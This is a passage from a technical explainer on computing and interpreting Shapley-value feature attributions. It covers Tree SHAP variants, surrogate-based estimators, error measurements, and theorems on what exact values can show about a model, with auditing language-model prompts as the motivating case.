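By the same argument, each input that must be absent gets −*c* *a*!(*b*−1)!/(*a*+*b*)!. Adding these values over all the leaves and averaging over the references gives the exact marginal Shapley values for that set of references. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) uses a similar path-by-path calculation for other ways of weighting coalitions.

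The running time is of order *TL* times the number of references, so users have a reason to keep the set small. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, note that Lundberg and colleagues used only 200 references in their experiments and that the SHAP library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000. The sampling variance is inversely proportional to the number of references, so "exact" values from 200 references are still estimates of the values the full data would give. Filom and colleagues avoid most of this error for CatBoost, a library whose trees apply the same test at every node on a given level. Their algorithm builds lookup tables in advance and returns values averaged over the whole training set.

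### The path-dependent variant

Path-dependent Tree SHAP needs no reference data because it uses the training counts stored in the tree. When a node tests a present input, the algorithm follows the branch that the explained case would take. When a node tests an absent input, the algorithm goes down both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training cases that took that branch.

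Lundberg and colleagues described this procedure as computing conditional expectations, which would make it an implementation of the conditional value function. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample with six rows of data and two inputs, x1 and x2. The combinations (0,0) and (1,1) occur twice each, and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. The tree tests x1 first and then x2.

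Suppose x2 is known to be 0 and x1 is absent. Two of the three rows with x2 = 0 have x1 = 0, so the conditional expectation gives a weight of 2/3 to the tree's output at (0,0) and 1/3 to its output at (1,0). The algorithm instead gives each output a weight of 1/2, because the tree splits on x1 first and three of the six rows went each way at that split. It doesn't adjust those counts for the fact that x1 is more likely to be 0 when x2 is 0.

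Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact conditional Shapley values from a table of data is #P-hard, meaning it is a counting problem at least as hard as any problem in NP. They conclude that no polynomial-time version of Tree SHAP can compute these values exactly, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that #P-hard problems have no polynomial-time solution. The difficulty disappears if the inputs are independent, because knowing x2 then gives no information about x1.

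### One function, two trees

Under the path-dependent variant, two trees that always give the same output can have different attributions, which an auditor would probably not expect. For example, a model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. In the data, (1,1) and (0,0) have probability 0.4 each, and (1,0) and (0,1) have probability 0.1 each. The case to explain is (1,1). Its output is 1 and the average output is 0.4, so the attributions for x1 and x2 must add up to 0.6.

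One tree for this function tests x1 first and another tests x2 first. The two inputs are symmetric in the data, so a training algorithm could equally well produce either tree.

| Inputs present | Marginal score | Conditional score | Path-dependent, x1 tested first | Path-dependent, x2 tested first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x1 only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
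| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit of x1** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.45** | **0.15** |
| **Credit of x2** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.15** | **0.45** |

In the tree that tests x1 first, half the training cases go to each side of the first test, and 80% of those with x1 = 1 also have x2 = 1. When only x1 is present, the algorithm follows the x1 = 1 branch and averages over x2, giving the correct conditional score of 0.8. When only x2 is present, it weights both branches of the first test equally and gives the marginal score of 0.5. The path-dependent game therefore uses the conditional rule for x1 and the marginal rule for x2, and testing x2 first would swap them.

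The leaf formula gives the same credits. Only one leaf has a nonzero value. Its *R* is 0.4, and the factors are 1/0.5 = 2 for x1 and 1/0.8 = 1.25 for x2. The credit is 0.4 × 1 × 1.125 = 0.45 for x1 and 0.4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.15 for x2.

Interventional Tree SHAP gives 0.30 to each input in both trees. With the reference (0,0), both inputs must be present to reach the leaf, so each gets half the credit. With (0,1), x1 gets all the credit, with (1,0), x2 does, and with (1,1), neither gets any. The credit of x1 is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.30, whichever input the tree tests first. Kernel SHAP gives the same result when it scores every coalition. Each input alone raises the score by 0.1, and the two credits closest to those values that add up to 0.6 are 0.30 and 0.30.

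The true conditional rule also gives each feature 0.30, so a preference for conditional attributions does not justify 0.45 and 0.15. The two features are interchangeable in the function and the data but not in the path-dependent game, so the unequal values do not violate Shapley's symmetry axiom, which requires equal values only for players that are interchangeable in the game.

An older method, known as Saabas values, follows the explained case's path down the tree and credits each input with the change in the average output at its test. Lundberg and colleagues had criticised it for making an input's credit depend on how deep in the tree its test was. They reported that Tree SHAP gives equal credit to all the inputs of an AND function. The function above is an AND function, but the path-dependent variant of Tree SHAP credits its inputs unequally when they are correlated. For the tree that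 tests x1 first, Saabas values would be 0.4 and 0.2, slightly closer to an even split than the path-dependent variant's values.

Using many trees can reduce the problem. If a model averages equal numbers of the two trees, the distortions cancel for (1,1), and x1 and x2 each get a path-dependent credit of 0.30. The distortions do not cancel for (1,0), where the path-dependent credits are 0.125 for x1 and −0.525 for x2, while the interventional ones are 0.05 and −0.45.

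### How general the problem is

Filom and colleagues, then at the lender Discover, built a less symmetric example in which training could plausibly produce either of the two trees. Their function takes the values 2.03, 1 and 2 on three regions of a square. They chose the probabilities so that the two trees score almost the same on the measures that training algorithms use to pick a first test. For 27% of the data, the input that path-dependent Tree SHAP ranks first depends on the tree.

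The predictions in that 27% are about 0.74 below average. Based on Filom and colleagues' numbers, the path-dependent credits work out to −0.49 for x1 and −0.25 for x2 in one tree, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. The marginal credits are −0.395 and −0.345 in both. A lender that had to name the main reason for a low score using path-dependent credits could name either input, depending on the tree, even though the model's behaviour would be identical.

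As the training set grows, path-dependent credits converge, but generally not to the marginal or conditional values. Filom and colleagues prove that path-dependent credits are built from ratios of the training counts at the leaves, whereas marginal credits depend on how much of the data falls in each cell of a finer grid. Most trees do not record those amounts.

The path-dependent variant has one advantage over the true conditional rule. It always gives zero credit to an input that no tree tests, even if that input is a perfect copy of one that the trees do test. But a tree can test an input that doesn't affect its output. Suppose the function returns x1, the data are the same as before, and the tree tests x2 first and then x1 on both branches. For the case (1,1), path-dependent Tree SHAP gives x2 a credit of 0.15, while interventional Tree SHAP gives it zero. A random forest could contain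 trees like this, since it often chooses each test from a random subset of the inputs. Nonzero path-dependent credit is therefore evidence that a tree tests the input, which is weaker than evidence that the model's output depends on it.

*TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) uses the path-dependent variant because the marginal rule scores unrealistic mixtures of inputs, which may make explanations open to manipulation. The objection is fair, but the path-dependent variant only partly avoids the problem. When only x2 is present in the tree that tests x1 first, the algorithm gives half the weight to x1 = 0, although x1 = 0 in only a fifth of the cases with x2 = 1. The variant's more practical advantages are that it is fast and needs no reference data. Wettenstein and colleagues call it the most widely used variant, while acknowledging that it can explain equivalent trees differently.

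It is easy to miss which variant produced a set of SHAP values, because a single setting in the SHAP library switches between them. Filom and colleagues give the interventional variant as the library's default, while XGBoost's own attribution function returns path-dependent values. An audit that reports only "SHAP values" for a tree model doesn't specify which game it used. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two variants diverge when inputs are correlated, as they are in most real data.

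### What a gap between Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP means

If an auditor runs Kernel SHAP and path-dependent Tree SHAP on the same tree model, the difference between the credits has two parts:

$$\hat\phi_{\text{kernel}} - \phi_{\text{path}} = \underbrace{(\hat\phi_{\text{kernel}} - \phi_{\text{marginal}})}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(\phi_{\text{marginal}} - \phi_{\text{path}})}_{\text{difference of definition}}$$

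Scoring more coalitions shrinks the first part towards zero. It has no effect on the second.

As a result, more computation can widen the gap between the two methods' estimates. In the two-input example, suppose Kernel SHAP has scored x2 alone but not x1 alone. It fits that score exactly, giving 0.1 to x2 and the remaining 0.5 to x1. Path-dependent Tree SHAP, on the tree that tests x1 first, gives x1 0.45. The estimates for x1 differ by only 0.05 because Kernel SHAP's sampling error of +0.20 nearly cancels the −0.15 difference that comes from the methods' definitions. Once Kernel SHAP has also scored x1 alone, its estimate for x1 falls to 0.30 and the gap grows to 0.15. Close agreement between the two methods would therefore be poor evidence that either estimate was right.

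With the same reference data as Kernel SHAP, interventional Tree SHAP computes exactly the values that Kernel SHAP estimates, so any difference between the two is sampling error. Interventional and path-dependent Tree SHAP values differ because the two methods define the model's output differently when features are missing. All of these comparisons require the same output scale, and boosted trees for classification usually sum to log-odds rather than probabilities.

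Sampling error alone can be large. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) compared Kernel SHAP with near-exact values of the same marginal game on 80 texts, using four text classifiers with 5,000 possible inputs each. Both methods used the same 30 references for each classifier, so all of Kernel SHAP's error came from estimation, not from a difference in definition. With 1,000 sampled coalitions, its largest error on any input was typically between 10% and 43% of the largest credit in the text, depending on the classifier. Kernel SHAP also took 3 to 20 seconds per text, while the near-exact method took less than a second but ran on a graphics processor. The classifiers were support vector machines, so the percentages do not carry over to trees, and 1,000 coalitions is a small sample for models with this many inputs.

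Lundberg and colleagues compared the methods on trees mainly by running time. They trained XGBoost models with 1,000 trees on random data and found that sampling methods took longer as the number of inputs grew, even with noticeable variation allowed in the estimates. For models of moderate size, Tree SHAP was several orders of magnitude faster. These timings are good evidence that Tree SHAP makes it practical to explain a whole dataset, but they don't show which game an auditor should choose.

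### Rounding errors in deep trees

Tree SHAP has no sampling error, but it does have rounding error because computers store numbers to a limited precision. In 2026, several groups found that this rounding error can matter in deep trees.

Li and colleagues tested Linear TreeShap, an earlier algorithm that cuts the running time from order *TLD*² to order *TLD*. It evaluates a polynomial at chosen points, then recovers the coefficients from the results. This second step magnifies small errors, and its condition number, which measures the possible magnification, already exceeds 100,000 at a depth of 20. To measure the error, they trained trees of increasing depth on advertising-click data with 11 inputs, few enough to compute the exact Shapley values by brute force. Linear TreeShap's error was up to 10<sup>15</sup> times that of their own algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. The ratio is that large partly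 because TreeGrad-Shap's error is tiny, but Linear TreeShap's error can also be large enough to make its credits useless.

The standard Tree SHAP algorithm does better, but it became unstable beyond a depth of 32 in a test by Wettenstein and colleagues. They trained deeper and deeper trees on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and checked whether the credits added up to the right total. The algorithm adds and subtracts large terms that nearly cancel, so small rounding errors in those terms can swamp the result.

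Both papers fix this by computing the integral in the leaf formula directly. Gauss–Legendre quadrature evaluates a polynomial at a few chosen points and takes a weighted sum. For a path with *d* different inputs, *d*/2 points, rounded up, give the exact integral. The two-input example needs only one point. The polynomial for x1's credit is 1 + 0.25*t*, and its value at *t* = 0.5 is the 1.125 used above. All the terms in the weighted sum of a leaf's polynomial are positive or zero, so cancellation does not magnify the errors.

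*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein et al.) always uses eight points. This is exact for paths with up to 16 different inputs, and in tests on deeper trees the remaining error was too small to show up in single-precision numbers. The method was also 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as the standard algorithm on the 12 models tested. XGBoost's developers have merged the CPU version into their code, for release after version 3.2.0, and the SHAP library uses XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models. Upgrading the software could therefore change a very deep model's attributions even if the model stays the same. Most boosted trees are much shallower than 32 levels, so this would affect few audits.

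Checking that the credits add up to the right total is a useful test of Tree SHAP, because a wrong total reveals rounding error. It is no test of Kernel SHAP, which forces the total to be right in every run. The check also can't detect a poor choice of game, since 0.45 and 0.15 add up to 0.6 just as 0.30 and 0.30 do. Quadrature-TreeSHAP computes path-dependent values, so on the two trees above it would reproduce the conflicting credits very precisely.

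### Why Tree SHAP cannot explain a transformer

Tree SHAP cannot run on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. The algorithm needs a list of leaves, the tests that lead to each leaf and, for the path-dependent variant, the training counts at every branch. A transformer has none of these because it computes probabilities from a prompt through many layers of arithmetic on continuous numbers, and its output cannot be described by a manageable list of regions with a constant value in each.

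Even neural networks much simpler than language models lack the structure that makes Shapley values easy to compute for trees. Each leaf of a tree covers a rectangular region of the input space, so Tree SHAP can check one feature at a time. ReLU networks divide the input space into regions with slanted boundaries, and Filom and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values are much more complicated for these networks. An auditor can still fit trees to a language model's scores and run Tree SHAP on the trees. The resulting credits are exact for the trees, but their accuracy for the language model depends on how well the trees reproduce its scores.

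## How far estimates fall from exact values in measured tests

An auditor can fit trees to a language model's scores and run Tree SHAP on the trees. Estimators built this way have some of the smallest measured errors. But researchers can measure an error only where they know the exact Shapley values, which limits them to small games and models whose structure makes those values practical to compute. Long prompts to large language models meet neither condition, so researchers can't measure the error there.

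### Why exact values are scarce

If each score takes a tenth of a second, scoring every coalition takes 27 minutes for 14 players, 39 days for 25, and about 1.8 million years for the 49 pieces of Mohammadi's flight question.

Tree SHAP computes exact Shapley values quickly for tree models, but there is probably no comparable shortcut for neural networks in general. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard. A fast method for doing so would therefore give a fast method for every problem in #P, a class of counting problems that includes counting how many ways of setting the variables in a logical formula make it true.

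Anyone who could compute Shapley values quickly could also quickly count the variable settings that make a logical formula true. A neural network can compute such a formula, with an output of 1 for true and 0 for false. Under the marginal value function, if every setting is equally likely, the score with no inputs present is the share of settings that make the formula true. By the efficiency property, the Shapley values add up to the full score minus that share, so subtracting their sum from the full score gives the share, and therefore the count.

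This result applies to the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that exact computation is generally feasible only when the model has structure an algorithm can exploit.

### Boosted trees as a surrogate

For a prompt split into 49 pieces, a tree surrogate's input is a row of 49 ones and zeros that records which pieces were present, not the text itself. Its target is the language model's score for that coalition of pieces. The auditor scores a few thousand coalitions and fits *boosted trees*, a series in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. The interventional variant of Tree SHAP then computes the trees' exact Shapley values, with the row of all zeros as its only reference. The path-dependent variant would be wrong here because its credits would depend on how often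 each piece was present in the sample.

The trees will not reproduce every score. If *f* is the surrogate and *v* the real value function, additivity splits each credit in two:

$$\phi_i(v) = \underbrace{\phi_i(f)}_{\text{surrogate}} + \underbrace{\phi_i(v-f)}_{\text{residual}}$$

Suppose a surrogate for the "not good" example gets one score wrong, predicting 2 for "good" alone when the model gives 3.

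| Words present | Model's score | Surrogate's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "good" only | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| **Credit of "not"** | **−3** | **−2.5** | **−0.5** |
| **Credit of "good"** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Tree SHAP computes the surrogate tree's Shapley values, −2.5 and 0.5, exactly, but each is half a point away from the model's own value. The error is in the tree's prediction, so a more precise Tree SHAP calculation would not help. Both sets of values add up to −2, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

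*SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) uses the surrogate's credits without correcting them. The players are the people or organisations that supplied training data to an image generator, and a coalition's score is the quality of a model trained on that coalition's data alone. Training a model for every coalition would take too much computation, so the researchers score images from the existing model instead. Their estimates therefore have two sources of error: the surrogate's prediction errors, and the difference between scores from the existing model and scores from retrained models. An auditor who scored a small open model in place of a closed one would add an error of the second kind, which more sampling would not reduce.

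### Estimating what the trees missed

*Regression MSR*, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, estimates the residual term as well. With *m* sampled coalitions, its estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(f) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S} \frac{w_i(S)}{D(S)}\,\bigl[v(S)-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *D(S)* is the probability of drawing coalition *S*, and *w<sub>i</sub>(S)* is the coefficient of *v(S)* in the Shapley formula, which is positive if *S* contains player *i* and negative if it doesn't. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, because every score is used to estimate every player's credit. Without a surrogate, the estimate is very noisy because its variance grows with the square of the scores. Using a surrogate makes the variance depend on the squared residuals instead, which are small if the trees fit well. The version with boosted trees is called TreeMSR.

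The correction makes the method *consistent*, meaning that it gives the exact values once the sample includes every coalition, but the method can still be biased. Trees fit the coalitions they trained on more closely than others, so the residuals on the training sample are too small, which makes the correction too small. *Cross-fitting* addresses this by splitting the coalitions into parts, correcting each part with a surrogate trained on the others, and averaging the results. This version is provably unbiased. Its error guarantee depends on how well the surrogates fit all 2<sup>*n*</sup> coalitions, which an auditor cannot observe.

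*ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) presents a surrogate method designed for language models. It relies on interactions in these models often being hierarchical, meaning that if a large group of inputs interacts, smaller groups within it tend to interact too. The method fits boosted trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and needs a tenth as many model calls as its predecessor, SPEX. To extract the most important interactions, it describes the trees with the same plus-or-minus-one patterns as OddSHAP and keeps only those with the largest weights, normally enough to cover 95% of the total squared weight. Its credits can therefore be wrong both because the trees missed something and because the method discarded part of what they learned. It has no residual correction, so it is neither consistent nor unbiased.

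Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) introduced *ProxySHAP* in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It computes credits directly from the trees without discarding any patterns, and can add the residual correction. It also credits pairs and larger groups for their joint effects, such as the −4 that appears only when "not" and "good" are both present. The correction reliably improved accuracy for single players but sometimes made estimates for groups worse, because its variance can grow in proportion to *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup>/*m* for groups of size *k*. Thies and colleagues recommend using the correction mainly in games with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of scores is far above *n*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. For triples in a 49-piece prompt, that means far more than 2,401 scores.

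### What the benchmarks measured

In tests on eight datasets, Regression MSR's average error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Gains this large depend on having enough scores for the trees to learn from. With few scores, TreeMSR did worse than Kernel SHAP. ProxySPEX, by contrast, does better than Kernel SHAP with up to about five scores per player, or 245 for the flight question, and worse with more.

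Thies and colleagues ran a much broader benchmark of 54 datasets, usually with 30 explained cases each. They measured error as

$$\text{relative squared error} = \frac{\sum_i (\hat\phi_i - \phi_i)^2}{\sum_i \phi_i^2}$$

with the sum running over groups instead of players when they tested interactions. A low value can hide large errors in small credits. If one piece of a prompt has a credit of 1 and the others have none, a relative squared error of 0.01 still allows one of the others to get a credit of 0.1.

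In games with up to 25 players, the exact values came from scoring every coalition. Larger games required models whose structure allows exact values to be computed without enumeration. Sorting the 54 datasets by size and model type shows the effect of this requirement.

| Model explained | Up to 25 players | More than 25 players |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (DistilBERT) | 1 | 0 |
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0 |
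| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 22 | 0 |
| Graph neural networks | 1 | 1 |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 24 |

All the large games use boosted trees as the model being explained, except one with 35 players, which uses a graph network. A boosted-tree surrogate has an advantage on boosted trees because it is the same kind of function as the model it copies. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias but reply that ProxySHAP kept its lead on the other types of model. That is a reasonable defence for small games, but there is almost no evidence about large games on neural networks, which is the case that matters to an auditor of prompts.

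Overall, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and a version of Kernel SHAP for interactions, often by several orders of magnitude. Most of these comparisons concern credits for pairs and triples. The only language game is the 14-player film-review test on DistilBERT that Fumagalli and colleagues used for OddSHAP. This game is so small that a large budget covers most of its coalitions, so several estimators' success on it is weak evidence that they would work on long prompts.

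Surrogate settings also affected the results. The default was 100 trees with a depth of six, but 2,000 trees with a depth of three did better in the largest games and when scores were scarce. Two auditors with the same saved scores could therefore report different credits if they used different tree settings.

The test closest in size to a long prompt used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Thies and colleagues explained 200 image–text pairs with about 60 to 72 players each, using Banzhaf interactions, which weight coalitions differently from Shapley values. They had no exact values to compare with, so they couldn't measure how far any credit was from its exact value. Instead, they added and removed inputs in order of credit and measured how quickly the score changed, which can show whether that order is useful. ProxySHAP beat both rivals, but the residual correction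 made it take about ten times as long without improving the result.

Butler's results on language models have a similar limitation, because they don't measure the error in Shapley estimates. ProxySPEX reconstructed model outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input a single number, which is good evidence that interactions matter in these models. But even exact Shapley values can reconstruct outputs badly, because no additive formula can represent an interaction. In the "not good" example, the exact values are −3 and 1, and each differs by 2 from the score of its word alone.

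Lu and colleagues compared their surrogate, SurrogateSHAP, with exact values in synthetic games with ten players and interactions among up to three of them. With 512 coalitions, its error was 0.010, much lower than Kernel SHAP's 0.085, but 512 is half of all the coalitions in a ten-player game.

### Provable bounds for small neural networks

Verified SHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, lets researchers test estimators on neural networks in somewhat larger games. It calculates limits on what a player can add to any coalition in a large family, rather than scoring coalitions one by one.

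The calculation represents a present player as 1, an absent player as 0, and an undecided player as the whole interval from 0 to 1, then passes these intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, if *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2*a* − *b* must give a result between −1 and 2. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, the range narrows to between 0 and 2. Boetius and colleagues use a refinement that tracks linear functions as well as intervals, which gives tighter limits.

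If Δ<sub>low</sub> and Δ<sub>high</sub> are the limits on what player *i* adds within a family *B*, then

$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\,\Delta_{\text{low}}(B) \;\le\; \phi_i \;\le\; \sum_B \Lambda_B\,\Delta_{\text{high}}(B)$$

where Λ<sub>*B*</sub> is the total Shapley weight of the family's coalitions. When the bounds are too wide, the algorithm picks an undecided player and splits a family into the coalitions with that player and those without. In the "not good" example, "good" adds 3 on its own and −1 after "not". Before any split, the best possible bounds on its credit are −1 and 3. Splitting on "not" gives two families with a weight of ½ each, and the bounds meet at the exact value, 1.

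In the worst case, the algorithm must keep splitting until every family contains a single coalition. It saves time when the network is nearly linear over large families, because the bounds there quickly become tight. Boetius and colleagues tested it on networks trained on standard tabular datasets, with 100 reference cases and a limit of ten minutes per explanation. The table gives median times for five of the datasets. "Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the bounds differs from the exact credit by at most 10% of the network's output.

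| Players | Scoring every coalition | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| 25 | failed | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| 27 | failed | 37 s | 322 s | failed |
| 30 | failed | 49 s | 322 s | failed |
| 60 | failed | 13 s | failed | failed |

The 60-player result is of limited use because bounds of plus or minus 10% are too wide to distinguish small credits from zero. If 60 equal credits added up to the network's output, each would be only 1.7% of it. The bounds could only confirm a credit much larger than the rest.

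The number of players is also a poor guide to difficulty. The algorithm could not find tight bounds for three datasets with fewer than 60 features (hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news). But it found exact values in 34 seconds for a handwritten digit image with 64 players, because the network's score was constant across many coalitions. Computing time also varied with the type of network. On a mushroom dataset, exact values took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear units and 670 seconds for one with smooth tanh units. All of these networks are far smaller and simpler than a language model.

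When compared with exact values on three neural networks, Leverage SHAP had lower errors than Kernel SHAP, as in earlier tests, but TreeMSR's performance varied widely from one dataset to another. TreeMSR's earlier success in large games had come from explaining tree-based models. The best estimator in a published ranking may therefore not be the best one for an auditor to use on a neural network.

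The bounds also come with a guarantee, which estimates lack. A single run of TreeMSR or Kernel SHAP is faster but gives no measure of its error. On the mushroom data, repeating TreeMSR 100 times to measure the spread of its estimates took 895 seconds at the largest sample size, long enough for Verified SHAP to compute the exact values many times.

### Choosing coalitions as the scores come in

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores so far to decide which coalitions to score next, whereas the estimators above choose coalitions without regard to which players have turned out to matter. Its surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every coalition. At each step, ShapleyOG scores the pair of coalition and complement expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Like OddSHAP, it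 fits only the odd part of the game.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 games with 13 to 111 players. Averaged over the 14 games that allowed every budget from 256 to 8,192 scores, it had the lowest error at each budget, and it sometimes needed only about half as many scores as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Results for individual games varied more. ShapleyOG ranked first at every budget in all five games with 64 or more players, which were presumably boosted-tree models, since games that large have too many coalitions to enumerate. On the one language game, again film reviews with 14 players, its average rank among the estimators improved from 2.9 with 256 scores to 1.7 with 8,192, which is half of all the coalitions. Rundel and colleagues don't know why some small games are harder for their method than others.

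The Gaussian process estimator is fast enough to be practical for language models. In games with around 100 players, choosing the coalitions took about a minute for 2,048 scores and about 15 minutes for 8,192. Given the same total time, it beat the other estimators when each score took at least a tenth of a second, which is realistic for a large model. It also gives a standard deviation for each credit, which is reliable only if the Gaussian process describes the game well.

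### What carries over to a long prompt

The split into surrogate and residual and the proof that cross-fitting removes bias both hold for any game, including a prompt of 49 pieces in a model with billions of parameters. The published error ratios may not hold for other games, because they depend on how well a surrogate predicts coalitions it has not seen. A budget of 8,192 scores covers half the coalitions in a 14-player game, but only about one in 69 billion in a 49-piece prompt.

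An auditor can still estimate the error without knowing any exact values. The simplest way is to fit the surrogate on one set of coalitions and compute the residual correction from a fresh, independent set. The correction is then an average of independent terms, so it has an ordinary standard error. A variance formula in Thies and colleagues' appendix indicates how large this could be. If the auditor draws every coalition size with equal probability, the standard error for a 49-piece prompt is at most about

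$$\frac{3.02\,R}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where *R* is the surrogate's largest miss on any coalition and *m* is the number of fresh scores. With a largest miss of 0.5 on the log-odds scale and 10,000 fresh scores, this is 0.015. That would be enough to tell a credit of 0.1 from zero, but it would not guarantee the right order for two pieces at 0.12 and 0.10. The auditor can't know *R* for certain, but can calculate the standard error from the spread of the terms.

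When Thies and colleagues used separate coalitions for fitting and correcting, their interaction estimates became less accurate, so they normally use the same ones for both. For an audit, separate sets are probably still better, because an estimate with a known error is better evidence, even if it is slightly less accurate.

Removing a highly credited player is a weaker check. Lu and colleagues did this in an audit of an image generator trained on skin images from ten hospitals. The generated images showed a correlation of 0.21 between sex and melanoma, and SurrogateSHAP attributed most of it to one hospital. Leaving that hospital out of the training data reduced the correlation almost to zero. This is convincing evidence that the hospital's data mattered, but it can't confirm the size of the credit, because the effect of leaving a player out generally differs from its Shapley value.

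An auditor could also build a smaller game from the same model and prompt and compute its exact Shapley values. Joining the 49 pieces into 14 blocks gives 16,384 coalitions, which would take about half an hour to score at a tenth of a second each. The auditor could then run several estimators on some of those scores and measure their errors on the model under audit instead of relying on a benchmark of film reviews. The test would miss interactions between pieces in the same block, which could be strong if a block contained a phrase like "not good".

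## What has been proved about exact Shapley values as explanations

An auditor who groups the pieces of a prompt into 14 blocks and scores all 16,384 coalitions gets exact Shapley values, with no sampling error. The auditor still has to decide what those values imply about the model. Several theorems bear on this, and many of the discouraging ones result from a problem with averages that already appears with two players.

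### How an effect can average out to zero

Suppose a score is 0 with neither of two inputs present, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second, and 1 with both. The first input adds 1 when it joins first and subtracts 1 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet removing it when both are present raises the score from 1 to 2. The second input has a Shapley value of 1, the full score, although removing it leaves the score unchanged. An auditor who used Shapley values to choose which input to remove would pick the wrong one.

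With two inputs, an input's credit is the average of its effect alone and its left-out effect. Any credit is therefore compatible with any left-out effect, as long as the effect alone makes up the difference. With *n* inputs, the left-out effect has a weight of only 1/*n* in the Shapley formula. For a 49-piece prompt, about 98% of the weight in a piece's credit therefore falls on prompts that lack at least one other piece.

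People read a Shapley value of zero as proof that a feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. That may well be true of those criteria, but Shapley values near zero are weak evidence for it.

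### Credits and small changes to an input

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem is about what happens near the case under audit when one input changes and the rest stay as they are. It has four premises:

1. The attribution method is *complete*, which is another name for satisfying the efficiency axiom.
2. The method is *linear*. If the model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's credit depends only on its own function.
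3. The input can vary over an interval around its present value, and some reference values lie outside the range of changes that the auditor is asking about.
4. The class of possible models is rich. It contains functions that behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

SHAP values are complete and linear. So are the attributions from Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the input being explained.

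The auditor has two hypotheses, such as "raising this input raises the score" and "raising it lowers the score", and must choose between them from the credits alone. *Specificity* is the probability of choosing the first hypothesis when it is true, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. *Sensitivity* is the same for the second. Under the four premises,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

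A coin toss scores 0.5 on each and so reaches the same total.

A model with one input is enough to show most of the proof. Suppose the model gives a score of 1 when the input is 5, and the single reference is 0. By completeness, the input's credit is 1 − *f*(0). Whether the score rises, falls or stays flat between 4 and 6 does not affect *f*(0), so a model whose score rises there can give the same credit as one whose score falls. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs of which only one matters. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any combination of credit and local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

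This is a worst-case result, and an auditor has one trained model, which may not be the worst function in its class. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures beyond the worst case. In a simple family of models, *ax<sup>n</sup>* − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the credit disagrees with the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all, for changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were near chance on images. The SHAP values were estimates, so sampling error may explain part of the failure, but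 the theorem holds for exact values.

The experiment is the stronger reason for caution, though it did not involve text. The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, which words do not, but Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to carry over to inputs with more than a few possible values, such as a price in a prompt. If the reference is a blank, the credit for "$200" compares $200 with no price, and the auditor cannot infer from it what the model would do at $210. If the auditor asks instead what happens when the price is blanked, the third premise fails and the theorem no longer applies, but the two-player example shows that the credit still does not determine the answer.

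### Why asking the model directly can work better

A direct test evaluates the model at the changed inputs that the question is about. Suppose the score cannot change by more than *L* per unit of an input, and the auditor wants to know whether a change of up to δ can move the score by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test using *n* random evaluations in that range never gives a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

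$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

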